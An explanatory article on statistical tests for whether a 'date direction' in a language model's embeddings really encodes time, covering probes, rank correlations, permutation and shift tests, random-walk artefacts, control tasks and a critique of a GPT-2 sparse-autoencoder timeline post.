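# Testing whether a direction in a model's embedding space really orders things by date

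## What it means for a direction to sort things by date

A language model turns a name such as "Isaac Newton" into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and does all its further processing of the name by arithmetic on such lists. Researchers call the space containing these vectors an embedding space. Training sets the numbers without anyone assigning meanings to the axes, so people look for structure afterwards. Several groups have reported finding a timeline, a direction through the space along which historical figures, songs, speeches or news articles fall roughly in order of date.

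A direction can order items by date for several reasons. The model may represent time, or it may represent vocabulary or topic, which change over the centuries and so correlate with date. With few enough items, the ordering can also arise by chance. Telling these cases apart takes a little algebra, and an example with five historical figures and two-dimensional vectors is enough to show most of it.

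### Vectors and scores

The practice of reading meaning into directions comes from static word vectors, which give each word one fixed vector learned from the words it occurs with. In these vectors, the step from "man" to "woman" roughly matches the step from "king" to "queen". Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, traces the directions now used for large models back to this pattern. The pattern was always less reliable than the famous example suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, report that GloVe, a widely used set of static vectors, solved 75% of one collection of such analogies and under 30% of a larger one.

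A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token it keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. By the later layers, this vector reflects the context as well as the word. For names of several tokens, *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) uses the vector at the last token. Other studies use the single vector that an embedding model returns for a whole text.

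A direction is a vector $d$ of length one. An item with vector $h$ has the projection score

$$s = h \cdot d = h_1 d_1 + h_2 d_2 + \dots$$

which measures how far along $d$ the item lies and ignores everything else about it. To order items along a direction is to sort them by this one number. In the table below the years of death are real and the vectors are invented; the text explains the last three columns as it reaches them.

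| Figure | Died | Vector | Score along (0.6, 0.8) | Year from best straight line | Score along (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charlemagne | 814 | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 1347 | 0 |
| Dante Alighieri | 1321 | (1, 2) | 2.2 | 1411 | 2 |
| Isaac Newton | 1727 | (3, 1) | 2.6 | 1427 | 1 |
| Charles Darwin | 1882 | (2, 3) | 3.6 | 1467 | 3 |
| Carl Sagan | 1996 | (12, 15) | 19.2 | 2087 | 15 |

The items need not be people or texts. They can also be features, which come out of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things: Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Their remedy is a second network that rewrites each activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

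$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, u_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly feature $i$ is active (zero for most features on any one input), and $u_i$ is the feature's decoder direction, the vector it adds to the reconstruction. Training penalises the reconstruction error and the total activation, which keeps the number of active features small. Researchers then describe a feature by the texts that activate it.

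Each $u_i$ is a vector in the model's space, so we can project it onto a date direction and check whether a feature for steam engines scores lower than one for smartphones. The date direction that researchers reported in GPT-2 in 2024 orders feature vectors like these. Features describe the model only indirectly, though. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that the dictionary an SAE learns depends on its training data.

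### Three ways to find a direction

The simplest recipe is to average some late items, average some early ones, and subtract:

$$d = \frac{\bar h_{\text{late}} - \bar h_{\text{early}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{late}} - \bar h_{\text{early}} \rVert}$$

If Charlemagne and Dante are the early group and Darwin and Sagan the late group, the early mean is (1, 1) and the late mean is (7, 9). The difference is (6, 8), which has length 10, so the direction is (0.6, 0.8). Newton's embedding wasn't used to calculate the direction, but its projection onto the direction falls between Dante's and Darwin's, which matches their chronological order.

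Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, build their direction from pairs of seeds, which are example texts of known date. They add up the differences within the pairs and score each text by cosine similarity, which equals the projection score when the text's vector has length one. They want each pair to differ only in date, but it is enough for the averages of the later and earlier seeds to differ only in date, because the sum of $K$ differences is $K$ times the difference of those two averages, however the seeds are paired. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a related method, which takes the average step between the vectors of successive years. In a plain average, the intermediate years cancel, leaving the last year's vector minus the first year's, divided by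 the number of steps.

A probe uses the dates themselves. It is a simple model, usually linear, that predicts a label from vectors. With the items' vectors as the rows of a matrix $A$ and their years in a column $Y$, Gurnee and Tegmark fit a ridge regression:

$$\hat W = (A^{T}A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^{T} Y$$

These weights minimise the squared error in years plus a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. On the five figures, after subtracting the means and with $\lambda = 10$, the weights are 23.6 and 30.0 years per unit, giving the direction (0.62, 0.79). This is close to the difference of means, and the formula shows why the two are related. When $\lambda$ is very large, the inverse has little effect on the direction, and $\hat W$ points along $A^{T}Y$. If the labels are only "early" and "late", in equal numbers, $A^{T}Y$ points along the difference of means. When $\lambda$ is small, the probe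 also corrects for coordinates that rise and fall together, so the two directions can differ.

The remaining recipe starts from the vectors for years, such as the tokens "1700", "1800" and "1900", and finds their first principal component, the direction along which they spread out most:

$$d = \arg\max_{\lVert v \rVert = 1} \sum_y \big( v \cdot (h_y - \bar h) \big)^2$$

If those three vectors were (5, 2), (5, 4) and (5, 6), the component would be (0, 1). The method doesn't use the order of the years, so any order it yields is less likely to be an artefact of fitting. For the same reason, the component may not track time. If year vectors differ most in how often each year appears in text, the component will follow that frequency instead. Its sign is also arbitrary.

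### Scoring the order

Kendall's tau compares items two at a time. Of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, let $C$ be the number that the scores put in the right order and $D$ the number they put in the wrong order. Then

$$\tau = \frac{2(C - D)}{n(n-1)}$$

which runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect one, with 0 for no relation. Along (0, 1) Newton comes out before Dante. That is one wrong pair in ten, and tau is 0.8. Spearman's correlation works on ranks. If $\delta_i$ is the gap between an item's rank by score and its rank by date, and there are no ties,

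$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i \delta_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

The same swap leaves two figures one rank out, and $\rho$ is 0.9.

Neither measure depends on how far apart the items are. R-squared does. It takes predicted years $\hat y_i$, true years $y_i$ and their mean $\bar y$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

A perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the mean year for every item scores 0. A probe can score below 0 on held-out data, meaning items not used to find the direction, if its predictions are worse than guessing the mean.

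Along (0.6, 0.8) all five figures are in the right order, so tau and Spearman's correlation are both 1. But the best straight line from scores to years puts Charlemagne's death in 1347, Darwin's in 1467 and Sagan's in 2087, with an R-squared of 0.40. The fit is poor because the 1,068 years from Charlemagne to Darwin take up 3 units of the direction, while the 114 years from Darwin to Sagan take up 15.6. Some rising curve would turn these scores into the right years, but no straight line will. Gurnee and Tegmark found a milder form of this in Llama-2. As they increased the number of principal components available to their probes from a small number, the rank correlation rose well before R-squared did. They took this to mean that the extra weights go into converting the model's own coordinates into calendar years. That is plausible, though a good rank correlation alone is compatible with much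 cruder arrangements.

The toy result would convince nobody in any case, since four of the five figures helped to define the direction that then sorted them.

### Four claims

With real vectors and thousands of items, people draw at least four conclusions from a plot of scores that rise with date, and they are not equally strong:

1. The dates can be read out of the vectors.
2. The same direction orders kinds of item that had no part in finding it.
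3. The order is due to time and not to something that changes with time.
4. The model uses the direction in producing its output.

Lee and colleagues give the readout claim an exact form. For a given model, place in it and distribution of inputs, a feature (here, the date) is linearly represented if some linear map predicts it with an average error below a stated tolerance. If any of these changes, the claim needs testing again. The evidence has to come from held-out data, because a linear probe with more weights than items can generally fit any dates, including shuffled ones, and the probes on Llama-2 had between 4,096 and 8,192 weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a sufficiently expressive probe can exploit noise to reach high accuracy. So the score also needs to be compared with a null distribution, which is the distribution of scores the same procedure yields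 when vectors and dates have no real link.

A probe that reads dates from a model's embeddings may have learned their order from its labels rather than from the model. Gurnee and Tegmark raise this problem for maps, and it also applies to dates. A model might have no timeline, only a yes-or-no feature for each century, with vectors $u_c$ at right angles to one another. A probe could still place everyone in the right century by setting its weights to $\sum_c t_c u_c$, where $t_c$ is the middle year of century $c$. The model's features would separate people by century, but the order of the centuries would exist only in the probe. Withholding a whole century while fitting tests for this, because a probe on separate century features would have no weight for the missing one and would place its members somewhere near the overall mean. Similarly, withholding a whole class of item, such as all books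 or all politicians, tests whether one direction serves every class. Overlapping features for periods that ignore century boundaries could still pass the missing-century test, as Gurnee and Tegmark concede.

The direction should stay fixed across kinds of items, because fitting a new probe to each kind shows only that each kind has some direction of its own. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), which concerns probes for truthfulness, recommends scoring one frozen direction across conditions and reporting the results beside those of refitted probes.

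Transfer to new items does not rule out a confound that they share with the original items. Books and politicians of the 1790s, for example, are both associated with the language of that decade, so a direction that transfers from one to the other may be tracking language rather than date. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) demonstrates the problem using a synthetic dataset and a representation that did not contain the probed concept. When the concept was uncorrelated with the model's main task, a probe for it correctly scored at chance, about 50%. The probe's accuracy rose as the correlation increased, even though the concept was still absent from the representation.

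To show that a direction orders items by date rather than by a confound, an experimenter has to separate the two. One can match items on topic or speaker, check how well static word vectors do on the same task (they also predict the death years of historical figures, as Barenholtz found), or assign the order at random so that nothing in the world correlates with it. Each method addresses some alternative explanations, but none addresses all of them. It is reasonable to doubt that a text-trained model has any representation of date left once vocabulary, events and names are removed, but an experimenter can still test whether the score follows the wording or the date when the two point to different periods.

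The claim about use needs different evidence. Lee and colleagues separate the formation of a representation (the path from input to vector) from its use (the path from vector to output), and a probe tests only the first. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls the disconnect between the probe and the original model a main limitation of the method. He describes experiments in which researchers repeatedly fitted linear probes for a property, projected out what the probes found, and measured how much the model's language modelling worsened. They concluded that probes do not always identify features the model uses.

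Showing that the model uses the date direction requires an intervention. Pushing the internal vector along that direction should move the model's answers to later years, while an equally large push along a random direction should not. Even a clear success would not show that the direction represents time, because a model can also use a direction that tracks old-fashioned wording. Controls for confounds are therefore still necessary.

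### When the name is wrong

Interpretability researchers name directions so that other people can rely on the names when monitoring or steering a model. If a "date" direction really follows vocabulary, nobody will notice on ordinary text, where vocabulary and date usually agree. But the direction will date a novel written last year in the English of 1750 two and a half centuries too early, and nothing in the score will reveal the error.

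The same thing has happened with a more important direction, one meant to detect whether a model registers that it is being tested. Several studies had trained probes for this by contrasting benchmark questions with ordinary chat. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained one on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and it labelled 98.8% of the benchmark questions as evaluation. She then had ordinary user requests rewritten in benchmark format, for instance as multiple-choice questions. The probe labelled 94.5% of those as evaluation, but none of the conversational test items. Rewriting requests in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe was detecting layout.

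A second probe, trained on data in which layout and purpose were no longer correlated, cut the error on rewritten requests to 7.2%. Devbunova takes this to mean that the probe learned the underlying concept. But the same probe labelled every prompt from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as ordinary use, so removing that one correlation did not produce a general detector of tests.

Directions for "correctness" have a similar problem. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell right answers from wrong ones, and varied whether the right answer was also the one to which the model gave the higher probability. Probes trained on questions where it was picked right answers on new questions better than a baseline built from the model's own probabilities, but probes trained on questions where it wasn't did worse than that baseline.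 The team also added a steering vector meant to favour correct answers to the internal state of Gemma-3-4B. On questions where the model already favoured the wrong answer, the vector made it favour that answer more strongly.

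## Random vectors that appear to be in date order

Those probes tracked a real pattern that was mislabeled, but vectors can also appear to be in date order when there is no pattern at all. Suppose a computer generates 20 vectors of 768 random numbers each (768 is the width of GPT-2's residual stream) and assigns each vector a random year between 1700 and 2000. The vectors are unrelated to the years, but a researcher can still find a direction that puts them in perfect date order, because the direction has 768 adjustable numbers and only 20 vectors to fit.

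### Fitting the order

Every direction puts the items in some order, so it helps to know how many different orders are available. Cover (1967), in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, counted them. His illustration was an art judge who ranks $n$ paintings, each with $d$ numerical attributes, by taking weighted averages of the attributes. Write $Q(n,d)$ for the number of rankings the judge can produce by changing the weights. Two paintings have two possible orders, and with a single attribute any number of paintings has only two, forwards and backwards. The rest follows from

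$$Q(n+1,d) = Q(n,d) + n\,Q(n,d-1)$$

We can see why by looking at the directions along which two points tie, which form a flat surface through the origin (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). The surfaces for all pairs of points cut the space of directions into regions, and the order changes only when the direction crosses from one region to another. A new point adds $n$ surfaces, one for its tie with each old point. Each new surface has one dimension fewer than the whole space, so the old surfaces cut it into $Q(n,d-1)$ pieces, and each piece splits one old region in two. The new surfaces add no further regions by crossing one another, because where the new point ties with two old points, those two also tie with each other, so the crossing lies on an existing boundary.

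In the plane, three points have 2 + 2 × 2 = 6 orders and four points have 6 + 3 × 2 = 12, half of the 24 permutations. In three dimensions, three points again have 6 orders, but four have 6 + 3 × 6 = 24, which is all of them. In general, $n$ points have every possible order once there are at least $n-1$ dimensions, provided that no three points lie on a line, no four in a plane, and so on. For 20 features, 19 dimensions are enough, and GPT-2 has 768, so some direction will sort them perfectly by date, whatever their years.

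With 768 weights for 20 items, a linear probe can also match the years themselves, so R-squared is 1 as well.

As the number of items grows beyond the number of dimensions, the share of all possible orders that some direction can produce shrinks quickly. Cover showed that for $n$ items in $d$ dimensions, this share equals the chance of getting at most $d-1$ tails in $n-2$ coin flips, where the coins' chances of heads are 1/3, 1/4 and so on to 1/n. For the five historical figures in the plane, the share is one in six. In a long series of these flips, most coins almost always land tails, so the share is practically zero when there are many more items than dimensions.

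That rules out perfect sorting of thousands of random items, but a plot of them can still look impressive. If we shuffle the years of 2,000 items and fit 768 weights by least squares, the average R-squared on those same items is 768/1,999, or 0.38.

Testing the direction on held-out items can reveal a false date order. If the direction was fitted to random vectors, new random vectors will have an average tau of zero along it, and the predicted years will usually be less accurate than guessing the mean. The held-out items have to be different from those in the fitting set, not just differently worded. If "Darwin" is in the fitting set and "Charles Darwin" is in the test set, the fit may only have memorised Darwin.

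### Searching for a good direction

A researcher can also get a timeline without fitting any weights, by trying many directions and keeping the best. How good the best one looks depends on how widely tau varies by chance. For $n$ independent items with no real link to their dates, tau averages zero, and Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, give its variance as

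$$\operatorname{var}(\tau) = \frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}$$

For 20 items, the variance of tau is 90/3,420 and the standard deviation is 0.16. A single direction chosen in advance has about a 5% chance of a tau beyond ±0.32. Out of 1,000 independent directions, about 50 will fall outside that range, and the best will typically reach 0.5. At 0.5, three quarters of all pairs are in the right order, which looks like a rough but convincing timeline.

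This is the problem of multiple comparisons, and it is common in interpretability work. An SAE dictionary can contain thousands of directions, and a researcher can also vary the layer, the token and the prompt. Using more items helps. With 200 items, the standard deviation falls to 0.048, and the best of 1,000 random directions reaches only about 0.15.

One remedy is to require a higher tau from the best direction. Dividing the usual 5% error rate by the 1,000 directions tried raises the required tau to about 0.6 on 20 items. That is safe, but too strict if many of the directions are near-copies of one another. A permutation test accounts for this overlap. It shuffles the years among the items, repeats the search and records the best tau, perhaps 999 times. If at most 5% of the shuffled searches do as well as the real one, the result is unlikely to be luck. *Permutation Testing for Dependence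 in Time Series* (2020) points out that such a test keeps its error rate for any choice of score when the items are independent draws from one distribution, so the best tau out of 1,000 can serve as the score. A direction built from seeds can be compared with directions built from randomly drawn seeds.

Each shuffled run has to repeat the search for a direction. Suppose someone tries a thousand directions, finds one with a tau of 0.5, and then shuffles the years for that direction alone. The shuffled scores will have a standard deviation of 0.16, so the real score will be about three standard deviations out and look like a one-in-a-thousand event. But in a thousand tries, about one direction would be expected to score that high by chance.

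In practice, the search also includes unrecorded choices, such as looking at the plot and then dropping a feature whose date seemed unclear. A permutation test can't repeat those choices, so where fresh items exist, it is better to fix the direction and test it on them. Shuffling also doesn't isolate time. It breaks the link between years and vocabulary as well as the link between years and vectors, so a direction that only follows vocabulary can also beat the shuffled runs.

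### Smooth change

The items so far were independent of one another, but vectors for successive years usually aren't, because the language of 1951 is close to that of 1950. A random walk can imitate this similarity without encoding the date. It starts with a random vector for 1700, and each later year's vector is the previous year's plus a random step. None of its coordinates tends to rise or fall.

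Yule (1926), in *Why Do We Sometimes Get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, considered two waves with the same period, a quarter of a period apart. Their correlation is zero over a full cycle, but over a short stretch each wave is usually close to a straight line, so the correlation is usually close to 1 or −1. A smooth series has few independent turns however often we sample it, and a few turns can easily match between two series.

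Rank correlation has the same problem. Xie and Zhu proved that the standard deviation of tau between two independent random walks approaches about 0.33 as the walks get longer. In their simulated pairs of 2,000 steps, tau was beyond ±0.5 in 13.8% of cases. The conventional test treats the steps as independent observations, so at that length any tau beyond ±0.029 counts as significant. It gave a significant result for about 94% of the unrelated pairs.

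A timeline compares one random walk with dates, which only increase, so tau varies more than it does between two independent walks. The walk's changes over two overlapping intervals share some of their steps, so they tend to have the same sign. Averaging this effect over all pairs of intervals gives tau a variance of 17/72 for a long walk, or a standard deviation of 0.49. A tau of 0.5 is therefore ordinary, even along a direction chosen before anyone saw the data.

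Milder dependence has a milder effect. Romano and Tirlea (2024), in *Permutation Testing for Monotone Trend*, study series that fluctuate around a fixed level. They show that the standard test of tau against time order, the Mann-Kendall test, can report false trends too often even in large samples. Their variance formula is equivalent to replacing $n$ by an effective sample size

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + 2\sum_{k \ge 1} r_k}$$

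where $r_k$ is the correlation between the ranks of items $k$ steps apart. If $r_k$ is $0.9^k$, the sum is 9, and 200 years carry about as much evidence as 10 or 11 independent items. Their remedy is to divide tau by an estimate of its own spread before comparing it with shuffled series. This works for series with a stable level, which a random walk lacks.

Principal components need no dates at all to produce a timeline from a walk. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out the components of a walk with many more dimensions than steps. They wanted to understand plots of how a network's weights move during training. At step $t$ of $n$, the score on component $k$ is proportional to

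$$\cos\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right)$$

and the component accounts for $6/(\pi^2 k^2)$ of the variance. The first component therefore holds about 60%, and its scores follow half a cosine wave, from one extreme to the other without turning. Apart from the arbitrary sign, every year is in the right place. Tau is 1, and a straight line from scores to years has an R-squared of 0.99. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the formula closely.

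The explanation is geometric. In that many dimensions, random steps are almost at right angles to one another, so by Pythagoras the squared distance between two years' vectors is proportional to the number of steps between them. The two ends of the walk are far apart, and the direction of greatest spread runs from one to the other. The second component separates the middle from both ends, so plotting the first two against each other gives an arch. (Word statistics can produce curves as well, by another route.)

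The order is real in the sense that we could recover it from a jumbled set of the vectors using the distances between them, so the dates can be read out of the vectors. But nothing in the walk represents time. The "date direction" is just the line along which the path happened to travel from start to end. The effect also depends on the path not turning back. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein added a pull towards the centre, the curves barely changed at a strength of 0.0001 per step, but at 0.1 they were unrecognisable after 1,000 steps.

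### Shuffles that keep neighbours together

An ordinary permutation test fails here because shuffling turns a smooth series into a jagged one, and jagged series rarely correlate by accident. Zhu and Xie (2026) proved this in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* for distance correlation, which also detects curved relationships. As two independent walks get longer, the probability that the test gives a false positive approaches one.

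The shuffled series need to be as smooth as the real one, so they can be made by sliding the real series in time. *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (2025) describes time-shifting as a permutation test that allows only circular shifts, in which every item moves the same number of places and the end wraps round to the beginning. *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (2020) slides one series up to $N$ steps each way against a segment of the other. With $N = 19$ and a 5% error rate, the unshifted score must be the highest of the 39 scores to be significant.

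The shift test requires the sliding series to be stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time. Neither the calendar nor a random walk is stationary. Circular shifts of a drifting series also create an artificial jump where the end meets the beginning. According to *A test for partial correlation between repeatedly observed nonstationary nonlinear timeseries* (2021), a single pair of series does not allow a test of independence without some assumption of this kind. An experiment repeated many times does, because one can pair a series from one run with its partner from another, but history can't be repeated.

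The remaining option is to simulate the drift by generating random walks with the same number of years and dimensions and similar step sizes, putting them through the whole procedure, and seeing how good their timelines look. A perfect order along the first principal component of year vectors is then weak evidence, since drift alone predicts it. The result depends on the model of drift, and even a correctly calibrated test may have little power. Xie and Zhu construct two walks in which each step of one is a function of the matching step of the other, yet their corrected rank tests detect the link only at the false-alarm rate.

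Held-out years help only if the experimenter chooses them carefully. A year withheld at random has both its neighbours in the fitting set, so it falls between them and passes the test. On average, even a whole century withheld from the middle of a random walk falls between the years on either side. Years after the fitted period are more informative. A random walk's later steps have no tendency to continue along a direction fitted to its earlier ones, so the expected score stays at its value for the last fitted year. A random walk would therefore not be expected to produce scores that keep rising through 1990 along a direction fitted on 1700–1900.

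### Control tasks

Held-out accuracy can also be misleading when the same items appear in both the training and test sets. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that use vectors from ELMo, a 2018 language model, to label each word in a sentence with its part of speech. Most words in a test sentence also occur in the training sentences, so a probe might memorise a label for each word.

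To measure this, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained a second probe of the same design to predict those labels. A probe can solve this control task only by memorising each word's label. The first probe's selectivity is its accuracy minus the second probe's accuracy.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
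|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the larger one also learned arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones, so its accuracy on the real task is weak evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. Accuracy and selectivity also rank ELMo's layers differently. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on the second layer (96.6%) than on the first, but more selective (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which gives probes there a shortcut.

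For dates, the recurring item might be a speaker. A probe trained on parliamentary speeches could learn to recognise each politician and associate them with a decade, and then do well on held-out speeches by the same people. The matching control task assigns each politician a random year. If the probe predicts the random years nearly as well as the real ones, it could have predicted the real ones without a timeline. If every item occurs only once, as in a list of distinct historical figures, the control task is the same as shuffling the labels and adds little to held-out testing.

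With numerical targets, it is natural to compare errors. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), a study of geography in language models, permutes the target values ten times, averages the resulting errors, and reports

$$1 - \frac{\text{error on real targets}}{\text{error on permuted targets}}$$

A date probe that is 60 years out on average, against 300 years for its permuted versions, would score 0.8.

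How the labels are randomized determines what the control can detect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position. On a measure of ranking accuracy where guessing scores 0.5, all 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The equivalent for dates would be to shuffle years only within each topic. If a direction beat that control, topic alone would not explain its score, but confounds that vary within a topic still could.

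Selectivity also depends on more than the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works through prompts scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels and was the least selective of those compared, though other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. *Probing via Prompting* questions the assumption that a probe learns a random task without help from the representation. That doubt seems justified, given how much selectivity varied between ELMo's layers.

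High selectivity is not enough to show that a direction encodes date, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* takes it to indicate that a representation genuinely encodes the target property. If we add one coordinate to the random vectors, the share of words in old-fashioned spelling, which falls steadily from 1700 to 2000, a direction along that coordinate will order new items correctly and continue past the end of the fitted period. It will also beat a permutation test that repeats the whole search, and its selectivity will be high. The tests are working correctly, because the scores do change with date even though the direction measures spelling.

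## The historical date direction among GPT-2's features

In a post on the AI Alignment Forum on 17 August 2024, Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and Neel Nanda described a historical date direction in GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They found the direction from year features and claimed that features with no direct connection to dates, such as one for Barack Obama, fall into historical order when projected onto it. Their evidence is mainly a plot, and they gave no permutation test, control task or correlation.

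### Eight dictionaries for one layer

Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, trained eight SAEs on the same vectors, the residual stream as it enters layer 8 of GPT-2's 12 layers. The smallest has 768 features, and each of the others has twice as many as the one before, up to 98,304. A typical token activates about as many features in the largest SAE (44) as in the smallest (35), but they come from a finer-grained set, and the mean squared reconstruction error falls from 2.72 to 1.14.

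The 768-feature SAE has one weekday feature, which activates on every day of the week. The largest SAE has ten, of which seven activate on a single day each and three activate on every day.

The team compared features by their decoder directions, which reflect each feature's effect on later layers. Features also have encoder weights, which determine when they activate, but training shapes those weights partly to avoid interference from other features.

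This choice means that each point in their plots is a dictionary entry rather than a piece of text. The study that inspired them used a different method to find the days of the week in order around a circle in GPT-2. One of its authors explained the method in a comment on Apollo Research's essay *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*. They grouped features with similar decoder directions, then rebuilt the model's activation vectors using only the features in one group, so their points were tokens in real text. According to IAIFI, an institute for AI and physics, they also compared each group's variance with what independent features would produce. The calendar post has no equivalent comparison.

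### A plane for the years

The team counted a feature as a weekday feature if the same weekday was the most active token in all 20 of the text samples that activated it most strongly. They then projected the weekday features from all the SAEs onto the plane defined by the first two principal components of the features' decoder directions. Features for the same day clustered together across SAE sizes, and the smallest SAE's single weekday feature was near the mean of the others. Month features showed much the same pattern.

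Selecting features by the texts that activate them most strongly can miss what else they respond to. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives an example from GPT-2, using a newer kind of SAE that learns groups of directions instead of single ones. One group covers days, months, years and seasons, but its top texts include sentences about Monday, Thursday and Friday, and those texts alone would suggest that it covers only weekdays.

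The method that had worked for weekdays failed when applied to years. The principal components of single-year features between 1900 and 2020 picked out a few features from the twenty-first century and none from the twentieth. A group of single-year features from one of the smaller SAEs appeared in the middle of the plot, which suggests the components captured little of what distinguished them.

The scarcity of single-year features was a problem. Only the largest SAEs have more than a handful, and most year features activate on a range of years or on other patterns, such as the starts and ends of decades. An SAE might therefore represent 1987 through several features active together. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom studied seven of the same eight layer 8 dictionaries and found that, although most features are independent, some occur together more often than their separate frequencies predict,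 especially in the smaller dictionaries. If SAEs represent years this way, a multi-year feature corresponds to a range of dates rather than a single date.

Llama-2-7B also has coarse features for time. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) applied a different method to that model, using the release dates of songs, films and books, and found features that separate the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. The best five each reached an R-squared between 0.34 and 0.44 on test data.

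Leask, Bussmann and Nanda then repeated the principal component analysis with the multi-year features included, and this time the year features ran counter-clockwise around the plot in order of date. Adding the multi-year features was sensible because it gave the analysis many more features and better coverage of the century. But this was a second attempt after the first had failed, and the strength of the result depends on how many such attempts the team would have made.

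### From the plane to a timeline

Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two principal components, each of length one. A feature with decoder direction $u$ then has two coordinates in the plane, $a = u \cdot p_1$ and $b = u \cdot p_2$. Because the years ran around the plot, the team converted these to polar coordinates, a distance from the centre and an angle:

$$r = \sqrt{a^2 + b^2}, \qquad \theta = \operatorname{atan2}(b, a)$$

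The function atan2 gives the angle of the point $(a, b)$ over the whole circle. The team then projected features unrelated to calendar years onto the same plane and plotted all of them by $r$ and $\theta$.

They interpreted the distance as how specific a feature was to a particular time. Features for individual recent years were furthest out, features for groups of years were in the middle, and features unconnected with the calendar were closest in. The angle seemed to follow the date, even for features unconnected with the calendar. A feature for Saddam Hussein came before features for Barack Obama and Mitt Romney, which came before one for Donald Trump.

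The team also reported clear failures. The direction placed "medieval" at about the same date as "fascism", and it placed "knight" considerably earlier than both.

The timeline is an order of angles, so it isn't a date direction in the usual sense of one projection score per item. The projection score of a feature along a direction at angle $\varphi$ in the plane is

$$s = r \cos(\theta - \varphi)$$

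which depends on distance as well as angle. Take a direction at 0°. A feature at 60° with a distance of 0.6 has a score of 0.3, while a feature at 0° with a distance of 0.2 scores only 0.2. The second feature lies exactly along the direction, but the first outscores it by being further out. If dates depend on the angle, sorting by projection score can therefore put features in the wrong order, and a linear probe, which has only such scores to work with, couldn't reliably recover the timeline. This doesn't make the timeline false, but the post's phrase "historical date direction" describes something simpler than what the team plotted. (Why years would form a curve at all is a separate question.)

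A circle also has no natural beginning, so someone has to choose where the timeline starts and which way it runs. If both choices are free, any three points at different angles can be put in the right order. The year features reduce this freedom by fixing the direction and the part of the circle they cover, but they constrain the placement of "medieval" and "knight" much less. The team looked for single-year features only from 1900 onwards, and the features became coarser for earlier dates. Placing a medieval word therefore means extending the arc far beyond the years that define it, and an arc extended far enough comes back round to the present.

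### Angles near the centre

The features for people and events, which are of most interest, are also closest to the centre, where small changes in position cause large changes in angle. A sideways shift of $\varepsilon$ changes the angle of a feature at distance $r$ from the centre by $\arctan(\varepsilon / r)$.

For a sense of scale, suppose decoder directions have length one. A random unit vector in 768 dimensions has a typical coordinate of $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036, along any axis. The table shows the effect of a shift of that size. Its last column assumes, for illustration, that the years from 1900 to 2020 span half a turn.

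| Distance from centre | Change in angle | Equivalent in years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 3° | 2 |
| 0.12 | 17° | 11 |
| 0.02 | 61° | 41 |

A shift that hardly affects a feature for the year 2016 could move a feature for a politician by a decade or more.

The team cropped the plot by distance so that 99.5% of the features in the 49,152-feature SAE were hidden, which leaves about 246. Presumably the hidden ones were those nearest the centre. That would make the crop partly justified, since it would remove the features whose angles mean least. But the post gives no reason for this particular cut-off, and keeping the outermost 0.5% leaves 246 points on any plane, including a meaningless one. For random vectors of length one, the share that falls further than $r$ from the centre of a plane chosen in advance is

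$$(1 - r^2)^{383}$$

and this equals 0.5% at $r = 0.117$. A real feature would have to be well beyond that distance before its position in the plane was notable in itself. Real decoder directions aren't random, so the figure is only a yardstick, but it would help to see how many of the named politicians pass it.

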